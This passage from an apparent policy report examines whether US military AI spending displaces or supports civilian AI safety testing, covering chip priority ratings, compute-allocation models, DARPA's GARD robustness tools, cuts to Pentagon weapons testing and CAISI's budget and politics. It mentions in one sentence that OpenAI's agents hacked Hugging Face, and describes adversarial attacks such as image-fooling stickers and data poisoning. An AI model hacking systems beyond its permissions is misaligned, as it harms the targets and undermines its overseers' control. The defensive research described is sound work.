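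The Pentagon routinely gives military contracts priority ratings, so it could rate an order of GPUs without announcing it. The department doesn't mention ratings when it describes its AI infrastructure. The $23.6 billion for suppliers also comes under the Defense Production Act, but it funds more production and doesn't itself move any order up the queue, so it isn't evidence that the Pentagon has used its priority powers for AI chips.

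The US government could use this power to require Nvidia, an American company, to deliver its available chips to the Pentagon first, but it cannot legally compel a factory in Taiwan to produce more of them. A priority rating therefore changes who waits for chips, at least at first, and has little effect on how many are made.

If the Pentagon took 5.9% of a year's chips, it would use about three weeks of production. If suppliers spread the delay evenly, every other buyer would wait about three weeks longer. They are unlikely to do so, because they have strong reasons to satisfy customers that spend $200 billion a year. A safety institute that ordered 64 chips could wait months, and the average price of compute would not reflect that delay.

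### Public machines, and perhaps military ones

Public computers can protect researchers from some of the effects of military demand. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers propose a project and, if accepted, receive time on government machines or computing donated by companies. The pilot has included Energy Department supercomputers, so civilian researchers can use some national-laboratory machines without working on a defence project. Britain's Isambard-AI serves a similar purpose.

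Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the NSF launched a centre in September 2026 to give AI researchers more access to computing power and other resources. How much this helps safety work depends on how much of the computing time goes to safety researchers. A centre open to all AI research also serves people trying to make models more capable, and there are many more of them than safety researchers.

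The Pentagon's data centres might be open to some civilian researchers. The department describes them as a "Joint and Interagency" investment, and an official told DefenseScoop that they would support AI across the federal government. CAISI, as a federal body, could plausibly use them. A secure site would suit its tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and companies might be more willing to hand over model weights if they stayed in a hardened building. But most university and non-profit researchers lack the clearance to enter.

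Even a tiny share of this capacity would be valuable. If civilian safety work costs $2 billion a year, as guessed earlier, and half of that goes on compute, a 4% price rise would cost the field about $40 million a year. Reserving 0.1% of the Pentagon's $46 billion infrastructure for civilian evaluators would give them capacity worth $46 million. This would not compensate those who had lost out, since a non-profit without cleared staff would still face the higher price. But the comparison suggests that the access rules could matter more to civilian safety work than the effect on chip prices.

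### Do companies' own choices matter more?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its compute among serving customers, capability research to build stronger models, and safety research. The starting shares are 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety. A regulator tries to make a catastrophic loss of control over AI less likely, while limiting how much service customers lose and how much progress slows.

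These shares are assumptions, but the safety figure is plausible. According to figures Gan cites, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, and therefore a smaller share of its total compute.

In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later risk. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If *s* is that share in per cent, the speed of learning relative to the start is:

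½ + ½ × √(*s*/5)

Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only 21%. More safety compute buys even less when most learning happens without it. The table applies the same formula with different amounts of learning that needs no dedicated compute:

| Safety's share of compute | None of the learning is compute-free | Half is (Gan's baseline) | 90% is |
|---|---|---|---|
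| 4% | −11% | −5% | −1% |
| 10% | +41% | +21% | +4% |
| 20% | +100% | +50% | +10% |

This model includes neither military demand nor chip prices. Learning depends on safety's share of compute, so a shortage that shrank all three uses equally would leave it unchanged. A harsher test applies the formula to the amount of compute and assumes that the company's safety team has a fixed budget. If military demand raised prices by 4%, the team would buy about 4% less compute and learn about 1% more slowly. With the 12% price rise, it would learn about 3% more slowly. Cutting safety's share from 5% to 4% would slow learning more than either price rise, and doubling the share would speed it up by far more than the Pentagon's order could slow it.

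Growth in the industry makes the military effect look even smaller. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At that pace, it grows by 4% in less than two weeks.

The model also indicates how much a different division of compute could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which a company developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Shifting more compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts this to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that safety research is productive enough for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

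A company can take compute for safety research from capability research instead of from customers. This delays stronger models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for those models. Gan finds that cutting capability research is the better option when it uses more than about 64% of compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. Based on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Companies in that position could make up for a price rise caused by military demand many times over without serving customers less during development.

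Even a temporary shortage of compute could harm safety research. In the model, knowledge gained early protects against more of the later risk, so it is better to give safety research more compute at the beginning. If a military order made chips scarce for two years and then led to more factories, safety researchers would get their extra compute when it was less useful for reducing risk.

If a company promises a fixed amount of compute for safety research, that amount becomes a smaller share of its total as the company grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. If a company's compute doubles every year, it has 16 times as much after four years, and 20% of the original stock is 1.25% of the new total. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share instead, so that the amount would grow with the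 company's compute.

None of this helps independent testers much. Gan's model includes only one company and no outside researchers, and a non-profit can't take chips from a product team when prices rise. Much of a non-profit tester's work is also running a set number of tests, so 11% less compute may mean 11% fewer tests, without the cushion that a company gets from studying its own models.

Military demand can also reduce the compute available to a company's safety teams when the Pentagon becomes a customer. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so the same chips can serve a military contract or run a safety experiment. If a new contract took 2% of a company's compute and the company cut every other use in proportion, safety's share would fall from 5% to 4.9%, and learning would slow by about 0.5%. If the company took the full 2% from safety, the share would fall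 to 3% and learning would slow by 11%. The Pentagon could ease this pressure by running commercial models in its own data centres.

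## Does defence money build testing capacity that civilians can use?

Defence money has paid for AI testing tools that anyone can download, which is at least one clear case of crowding in. But military testing doesn't automatically grow with military AI spending. As the Pentagon expanded its AI plans in 2025 and 2026, it cut the independent office that checks whether weapons work, and it had filled only three of its ten posts for overseeing the responsible use of AI.

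### Why would an army pay for safety research?

Armed forces need AI systems that keep working when an enemy is trying to make them fail. Matt Turek, an official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research for the Pentagon, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that a specially designed sticker on a tank could make an image-recognition system classify the tank as a school bus. Civilian evaluators have a similar problem with users who try to get round a chatbot's safeguards. In both cases, average performance is a poor guide to safety because attackers look for the inputs the system handles worst.

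The military also uses some of the same AI models as civilians. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 war with Iran, through Palantir's command software, Maven Smart System. A fault that Pentagon testers find in Claude may also affect civilian users.

DARPA says it invested more than $2 billion in AI through one campaign, AI Next, between 2018 and 2024. For fiscal 2025 the White House requested another $310 million for AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI. Neither figure is a safety budget, but several DARPA programmes have asked questions that civilian safety researchers also ask:

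- XAI worked on explaining AI decisions to the people who use them.
- Assured Autonomy looked for evidence that autonomous systems will behave safely.
- AIQ seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do.
- SABER tests the security of AI used on the battlefield.

Civilians would probably benefit more from some of these than others. A published mathematical guarantee applies to any system that meets its assumptions, civilian or military. A list of weaknesses in a particular battlefield system would help an enemy, so the Pentagon has good reason to keep it secret.

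### What did GARD produce?

The best-documented example of crowding in is GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), DARPA's programme on attacks like the tank sticker. Intel (2020) announced that it would lead one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology in a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" project. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, when the programme was due to end, and nothing for 2025.

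Before GARD, most defences worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple measures with little relevance to real security. GARD built a shared testbed, Armory, to make the tests harder. Researchers use it to run known attacks against a defence in a realistic scenario, then change the scenario and run them again. This can expose a defence that works only in the conditions its inventor chose.

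DARPA's *GARD* page lists four resources that the programme made available to other researchers:

| Resource | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Armory | Repeatable, large-scale tests of defences |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Software for attacking and defending models, including attacks that corrupt training data or copy a model |
| APRICOT | Data for testing whether printed patches fool object-detection systems |
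| Google Research Self-Study | Simple example defences for researchers to practise on |

ART began outside GARD as a way for academics to share their work, and the programme then developed it further, according to DARPA (2021). A civilian body under the Linux Foundation now maintains ART, and the Pentagon's own testers use a selection of its tools called HEART. MeriTalk reported that GARD's manager argued for this openness by comparing AI security with cryptography, where public attempts to break a system help to improve it.

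A rough calculation shows how much publication matters. At the earlier guess of $1 million a year per safety worker, GARD's $10 million request would pay for ten people for a year. Suppose all ten came from civilian safety work, a pessimistic assumption because universities and companies did much of the research. Free tools that saved 200 civilian testers 5% of their time would make up for the loss in a year, and could keep saving time for years. If the tools were classified, civilian safety work would lose the ten people without gaining the tools.

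GARD's public tools are a poor fit for some of the work civilian testers do. DARPA's examples mostly concern systems that classify images or other sensor data. A dataset of printed patches can't show whether a language model is hiding its intentions from an evaluator.

### Has testing grown with AI spending?

The Pentagon's main AI office was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until autumn 2026, when it became the Super Intelligence Office. It develops a set of testing tools called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists ART, Armory and the XAI Toolkit as already open source. The XAI Toolkit shows which parts of an image most affected a model's prediction. In November 2024 the software company Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract from CDAO to keep developing the XAI Toolkit and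 another open-source toolkit that tests models on realistically altered images.

The office has had more trouble with staffing. In February 2026, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI, but only three of the ten authorised Responsible AI posts were filled, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The armed services and defence agencies do much of the oversight themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, still recommended action on the staff shortage when it reviewed the office's work in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026.

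The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. GAO reports that under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, the term includes using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Money spent under that label may therefore go to things a civilian evaluator wouldn't count as safety work.

Independent weapons testing shrank sharply. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

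| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Counts of the original staff differ. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military personnel worked there before the cut, while Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives 126 authorised civilian posts. By any of these counts, the order removed more than 60% of the civilian workforce, though some posts later returned. Senator Warren’s office (2025) said the order also cut the office's budget by almost 80%.

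The office's oversight list fell from 265 weapons programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. But the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.0 to 3.8. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this made it more likely that troops would get weapons with undocumented faults. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies.

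The office tests all kinds of weapons, so these figures don't measure AI testing alone. There is also no evidence that AI spending caused the cut. Hegseth's memo called some of the office's work redundant and projected savings of $300 million a year. But the cut shows that a military can plan much larger AI purchases while reducing independent testing.

It is harder to say whether total spending on AI assurance has kept pace, because that depends on what counts as assurance. GARD's $10 million request was about 0.6% of the $1.8 billion the Pentagon sought for AI research and development in fiscal 2024. The $310 million request for AI Forward was equal to about 17% of the 2025 AI figure. Counting only GARD leaves out other work on reliability, while counting all of AI Forward probably includes research that isn't about assurance.

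### What did the June 2026 memorandum promise?

President Trump made assurance one of four pillars of military and intelligence AI policy in June 2026, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what civilian researchers call alignment. Steerability research done under this policy could therefore be directly useful to them.

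The memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research on all four properties and calls for an AI test range, but both depend on Congress funding them. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Two White House officials would then review the methods before publication "where appropriate". The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that a standard's value depends on the means to verify it, including independent evaluation, skilled people and compute.

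Some requirements under the assurance pillar don't concern safety in the civilian sense. One is that no company be able to disable or substantially change a military AI system without the government's approval. This protects the armed forces from their suppliers but does little to protect the public from a dangerous model.

The memorandum could also draw people away from civilian work. It directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and calls for a reserve of outside experts to help with national security problems. Civilian testing would benefit if reserve members kept their civilian jobs and brought back what they learned, but their employers would lose that time if they spent months on classified problems.

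The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI. CAISI can still work with defence agencies, but the memorandum gives it no part in writing the test methods.

### How do military grants affect academic research?

The Pentagon can influence civilian research without hiring anyone, by choosing which problems to fund. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined this influence using Pentagon calls for grant proposals from late 2007 to late 2023. They downloaded 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website and kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon. After they removed everything that wasn't a PDF, 7,187 documents remained.

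The researchers used software to search the documents, group repeated calls from the same programme and sort passages into 40 topics. They then read selected documents closely, including three recurring basic-research programmes and a set of DARPA calls about AI on the battlefield. They describe the results as indicative and did not try to measure how common each pattern was.

They found that calls for basic research often steered applicants towards military needs. One fellowship invited "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but required a connection to long-term national security. Its aims included training students for the defence workforce. A researcher who wants the grant has a reason to choose a problem with that connection before writing the proposal.

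AI also spread into the fellowship's other subjects. In 2016 its neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. In later calls, the topic included neuroscience to inspire new kinds of AI, and interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems. This resembles the kind of capacity loss in which headcounts and budgets stay the same but the work becomes less useful to civilians.

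But the Pentagon was also partly following researchers' interests, since new AI techniques appeared in its grant calls soon after they became prominent in academic research. Widder and colleagues call this two-way influence "mutual enlistment". The study covers the calls, not the research that followed, so it can't show that military work displaced civilian work. Measuring how much the grants changed research would require comparing the later work of researchers who won them with that of similar researchers who narrowly missed out.

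Some of the military funding calls that worry Widder and colleagues are good for safety research. These calls follow a pattern the researchers call "one small problem", in which the funder praises a technology, names a remaining flaw and offers money to fix it. A 2021 call, for example, praised reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, for its success at games like chess and Go, but questioned its use on practical problems. Calls from 2020 and 2021 also noted that small disturbances can defeat deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and that it offers few guarantees about behaviour. Widder and colleagues see the pattern as a way to justify more military research, but the money also pays academics to study why AI systems fail, which matters to civilians whatever the funder's motive.

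Basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development funding in 2022. Basic research received about a third as much as applied research, so it made up less than 2.5% of the total.

### Do AI companies test safety in the right way?

Sharing methods helps only if the methods are sound. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies and safety organisations use the terms of safety engineering without its substance. They think company-style evaluations are a weak substitute for established military testing, and that using them instead would make weapons less safe.

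In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk is acceptable for a particular use. Engineers turn that decision into a required failure rate, look for ways the system could cause harm, and gather evidence that the system meets the requirement. They present the argument and evidence in a safety case. In the strictest category that Khlaaf and West cite, a safety function may fail at most once per 10,000 times it is needed.

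General AI tests don't show whether a model is safe for a specific use. Khlaaf and West compare them with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. Similarly, a high score on a set of puzzles can't establish that a model is safe for selecting targets. They also object to companies setting their own safety targets, arguing that elected representatives and regulators should decide how many deaths are acceptable.

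The best reply is that the two kinds of testing serve different purposes. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon has not malfunctioned, because it has done what the user asked. A general-purpose model also has no single use to certify. Somebody has to find out what it can do before anyone can list the hazards for a safety case, and capability tests are one way to do this. Khlaaf and West reply that misuse is an old problem and that such tests are too general to reveal the hazards of a specific system. They accept, however, that applying systematic safety thinking to capability tests can be constructive.

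A required failure rate is also harder to demonstrate when someone is attacking the system. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At the earlier illustrative price of $3 a run, this would cost only $90,000. But the result holds only if the tests resemble real use. An attacker who finds one input that always causes a failure can keep using it, even if the system passed all 30,000 tests.

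Khlaaf and West have the better argument about weapons and other systems with a defined use, because a commander needs evidence of how the system performs in the conditions where troops will use it. They are less convincing when they dismiss concerns about AI acting on its own as speculative. OpenAI's agents have since hacked Hugging Face, and a tester who looks only for failures in the intended use could easily miss such behaviour.

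Khlaaf and West point out that military and civilian safety standards influence each other. If the Pentagon accepted general benchmark scores as proof of safety, power station operators might expect regulators to do the same. But a civilian institute could also follow good military practice by stating what a system will be used for, setting the acceptable failure rate before testing, and publishing how the evidence supports the conclusion.

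### When can civilians use the results?

The simplest way for defence-funded work to help civilians is publication, and GARD published its work. The historical evidence on secrecy suggests that classified programmes will help civilians less. Joint projects can reach some civilians without full publication, for example when CAISI tests models with defence agencies or through Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research. Outsiders need to know who runs a military programme to arrange such work, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that this has become harder to find out. In November the Super Intelligence Office's website named only two officials, and the Pentagon declined to confirm who directed Maven Smart System.

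Even published results are of little use to civilians unless military and civilian systems fail in similar ways. An army and a bank could both use a test of whether an AI agent stays within its permissions, or a method for detecting when a model receives inputs unlike its training data. A test of how well a camera identifies tanks through smoke has few civilian uses, although the method for generating realistic smoke might have more.

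Common standards make results comparable. Suppose a military tester counts a failure only when a mission fails, while a civilian institute counts every time an agent exceeds its permissions. The same agent could have a failure rate of 1% in one report and 20% in the other. The June memorandum could help, because it calls for rules on AI in national security systems to be as consistent as possible with the civilian government's rules. JATIC's common software protocols also make it easier for testers to combine tools from different developers.

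Much of a tester's skill is hard to write down, so some of it spreads only when people change jobs. The cuts at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office may have released experienced people whom civilian institutes could hire. Secrecy rules might prevent them from sharing their old results, but they would still know how to plan a realistic test and recognise a misleading one. To hire them, a civilian institute would need a vacancy and a competitive salary, and CAISI's pay scale makes such a salary difficult to offer.

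## What has happened in the United States?

There is no sign that the main US civilian testing body for AI has lost money to the military. Congress gave it about $10 million a year from 2024 to 2026, and the White House asked for more than double that for 2027. But in 2026 the administration removed the body's new director after four days and stopped it from publishing its findings. Intelligence agencies also gained more control over testing that year, and the Pentagon tried to make the AI company Anthropic give up limits on military use of its models.

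### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" to reflect a shift towards innovation and standards, MeriTalk reported. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains part of NIST, in the Commerce Department.

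Its funding has changed less than its name:

| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Appropriated |
| 2025 | $10 million | Appropriated |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| 2027 | $27 million | Requested |
| 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation in a bill that has passed only a House committee |

According to the statement that accompanied the 2026 law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST was to spend at least $55 million on AI, but no more than $10 million of it through CAISI. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million.

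The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, a budget of $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for compute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding.

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. By November it still hadn't done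 so, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI also became less visible to the public. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, but Transformer's sources said it was still testing advanced models.

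Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre were asked in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

More influence would help CAISI, because even good tests have little effect if nobody has to act on the results. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted it, but that the results had little bearing on the decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several 2026 models list weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, so these lists are weak evidence about the quality of its work.

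### How much more could Congress provide?

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre permanently in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

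Transformer's sources gave a more procedural reason for the low figure. A House rule stops bills from authorising more for an agency than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million for the centre, but it would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats objected to how broadly it did so. The larger sum was therefore tied to a dispute that had nothing to do with the military.

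IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million to do all of it. IFP wants a larger centre, but it explains its assumptions. The White House's $27 million request is also close to IFP's lower figure.

The centre's budget depends on the annual bill that funds the Commerce and Justice departments and several science agencies. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 in May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate committee's text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft in mid-November.

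Neither bill has become law, so the centre is funded by the same stopgap as the Pentagon. The U.S. House of Representatives proposed extending the stopgap to March without including a full-year Commerce bill. Stopgaps generally limit agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so under that extension the centre would probably wait until at least the spring for most of any increase.

### Could defence have taken the money?

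Congress funds defence and civilian science through separate spending bills, but an overall limit can still link them. Each year the appropriations committees divide a total among twelve bills. If the total is fixed, a larger defence bill leaves less for the other eleven. If extra defence spending cut each of those by 3%, and everything they fund shrank by the same percentage, the centre's $10 million would fall by $300,000, a little less than the cost of one specialist.

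In 2024 and 2025 the law capped defence and non-defence spending separately, so cutting civilian agencies would not have made room under the defence cap. Those caps have expired, which makes a direct trade-off easier in 2027. The committees still track the two kinds of spending separately. In the House bill that covers the centre, $7.2 billion counts as defence and $70.1 billion as non-defence, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*.

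Most of the Pentagon's 2027 AI and drone request did not compete with civilian programmes for funding because it depended on reconciliation. Any part of it that the Senate committee moved into the ordinary defence bill could compete with them. However, the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also recommends $81.06 billion for the bill that funds the centre, about $3 billion more than in 2026. The House proposed a cut of $670 million.

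The administration's own request looks more like competition. It seeks a record sum for defence and would cut the Commerce, Justice and science bill by 9.0% and the Commerce Department by 12.4%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). But a government that wanted a larger military and a smaller civilian state would make both changes even if neither paid for the other, so the totals can't show that one caused the other.

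The details of NIST's request are better evidence. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would cut the agency from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million. About two-thirds of that reduction comes from ending one-time projects that members of Congress had added, and without them the cut is about 28%. In the middle of these cuts, the request raises CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and adds 34 posts. It is the only programme increase in the whole request:

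| NIST programme | Change requested for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (all for CAISI) | +$16.1 million |
| Quantum science | −$29.5 million |
| Biotechnology | −$20.4 million |
| Core measurement research | −$52.9 million |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | −$4.5 million |

This budget would give the civilian testing programme more money while cutting other civilian research. If military AI were displacing civilian testing, the programme should have lost money too. NIST says the cuts to quantum science and biotechnology would help it meet its legal duties cost-effectively and concentrate on priorities, and it doesn't mention defence as a reason.

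The bill that funds the centre also pays for NASA, the FBI and the 2030 census, so the centre competes with them for money more directly than with the Pentagon. The Senate committee says the census will need substantial extra money. In 2026 Congress spent $663 million of NIST's budget on projects requested by individual members, about 66 times what it allowed CAISI. Those projects had support from particular states and districts, whereas a small testing centre has no obvious local supporters.

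Defence spending could still have had an effect, since Congress might have given CAISI more if the armed forces had wanted less. But nobody has produced a document showing that CAISI lost money to defence, and the White House's request suggests that it didn't.

### Politics, science cuts and hiring

Political opposition to regulation explains some of what happened to the centre, though it fits the changes in leadership better than the budget. Transformer reports that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. But several of the administration's allies want the centre to have more money. The committee's Republican chairman supported raising its funding (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). The America First Policy Institute also supported an increase in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*,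 and urged Congress to protect the centre from political turnover. The disagreement seems to be mainly about who controls the centre and what it may publish.

General cuts to science are a weaker explanation. Congress rejected the administration's proposed cut to NIST's research in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, but CAISI's allocation still didn't grow. NIST's main research account rose by $392 million that year, but $405 million of the account went to projects requested by members of Congress, so the rest shrank slightly. For 2027, the House bill would cut the research funding outside those projects by $119 million, to $725 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That would leave NIST with less spare money to move to CAISI.

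Civilian agencies can face cuts even when their work serves national security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in 2026 than in January 2025, and the 2027 budget request would also cut its funding by $707 million, MeriTalk reported.

The administration has also put a lot of civilian money into AI, but not much into testing it. In July the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, drawn from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). This is about 185 times the centre's 2027 request. A scientist who uses AI to search for new materials doesn't test whether the model is dangerous, so civilian AI spending can grow while safety work stays small.

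Hiring limits how fast the centre can expand. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress it was hard to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the centre needed resources to attract people for "tours of duty". NIST expects the 34 new posts to take time to fill, so its request budgets for only 25 full-time staff in the first year.

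Pay for those posts is a small part of the request. The 34 salaries total $4.9 million a year, an average of about $146,000. Doubling them would cost another $4.9 million, less than a third of the proposed increase, and would bring the average to the top of Anduril's advertised range. Federal pay rules are the obstacle to such raises, although IFP says that NIST can use special powers to pay senior researchers more. If the centre gets more money without those powers, it might still be unable to hire experienced staff.

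The evidence suggests that the centre is small because Congress never gave it much priority, and that White House decisions caused most of the disruption in 2026. Hiring problems would slow its growth even if Congress approved the full $27 million.

### Testing for national security

National security has given the centre work as well as a reason to ask for money. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health to test models for security risks. By March 2026, CAISI was coordinating agencies and testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, according to a NIST presentation (2026).

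Under the 2027 request, $11 million of the $16 million increase would go to rapid tests of American and foreign models, including tests for national security threats. The new posts include two for senior specialists in offensive hacking. If Congress approves the request, security concerns will have helped to bring in funding for civilian evaluators, a form of crowding in. The evaluators could use some of the same skills to study risks unrelated to war.

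Defence agencies could also pay the centre directly. IFP points out that federal law lets one agency buy services from another, so the Pentagon could commission an evaluation and CAISI could use the money to keep a team together. IFP calls this a stopgap, and it could take staff away from civilian work. If five of the centre's 40 evaluators spent a year on a Pentagon order, only 35 would be left for other tests unless the payment covered extra staff.

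In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave security agencies a leading role in testing advanced AI models. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. Because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, a military agency now has a formal role in testing commercial AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives NIST's director only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary. Companies may submit models for review up to 30 days before a wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

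A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported the order to stop publishing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited the two events together in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI work with the agency and, where possible, publish its research. He noted that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers.

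The halt is the best American example of a security programme possibly reducing what civilians get from safety work, though timing alone doesn't show that the NSA's new role caused it, and the executive order covers only hacking abilities. Before the halt, CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Budd says these helped businesses avoid unsafe systems. In its 2027 request, NIST planned for CAISI to publish eight reports that year with the extra money and four without it, so the halt deprived civilians of reports that even the smaller budget was meant to provide.

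Lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre out of Commerce, perhaps to the Energy, War or State departments. The Energy Department has supercomputers and nuclear expertise that would help with some tests. The centre might get more money and secure facilities in the War Department, but its staff would become part of military capacity, and the country would need another civilian body to do the centre's old job. The House Science Committee's more cautious bill lets the Commerce Secretary study a move within Commerce and recommend new powers and funding (House Science Committee (2026)).

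### The $200 million contracts

AI companies employ far more safety staff than CAISI, so defence spending could affect safety work more through its influence on companies than through the centre's budget. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI tools for national security.

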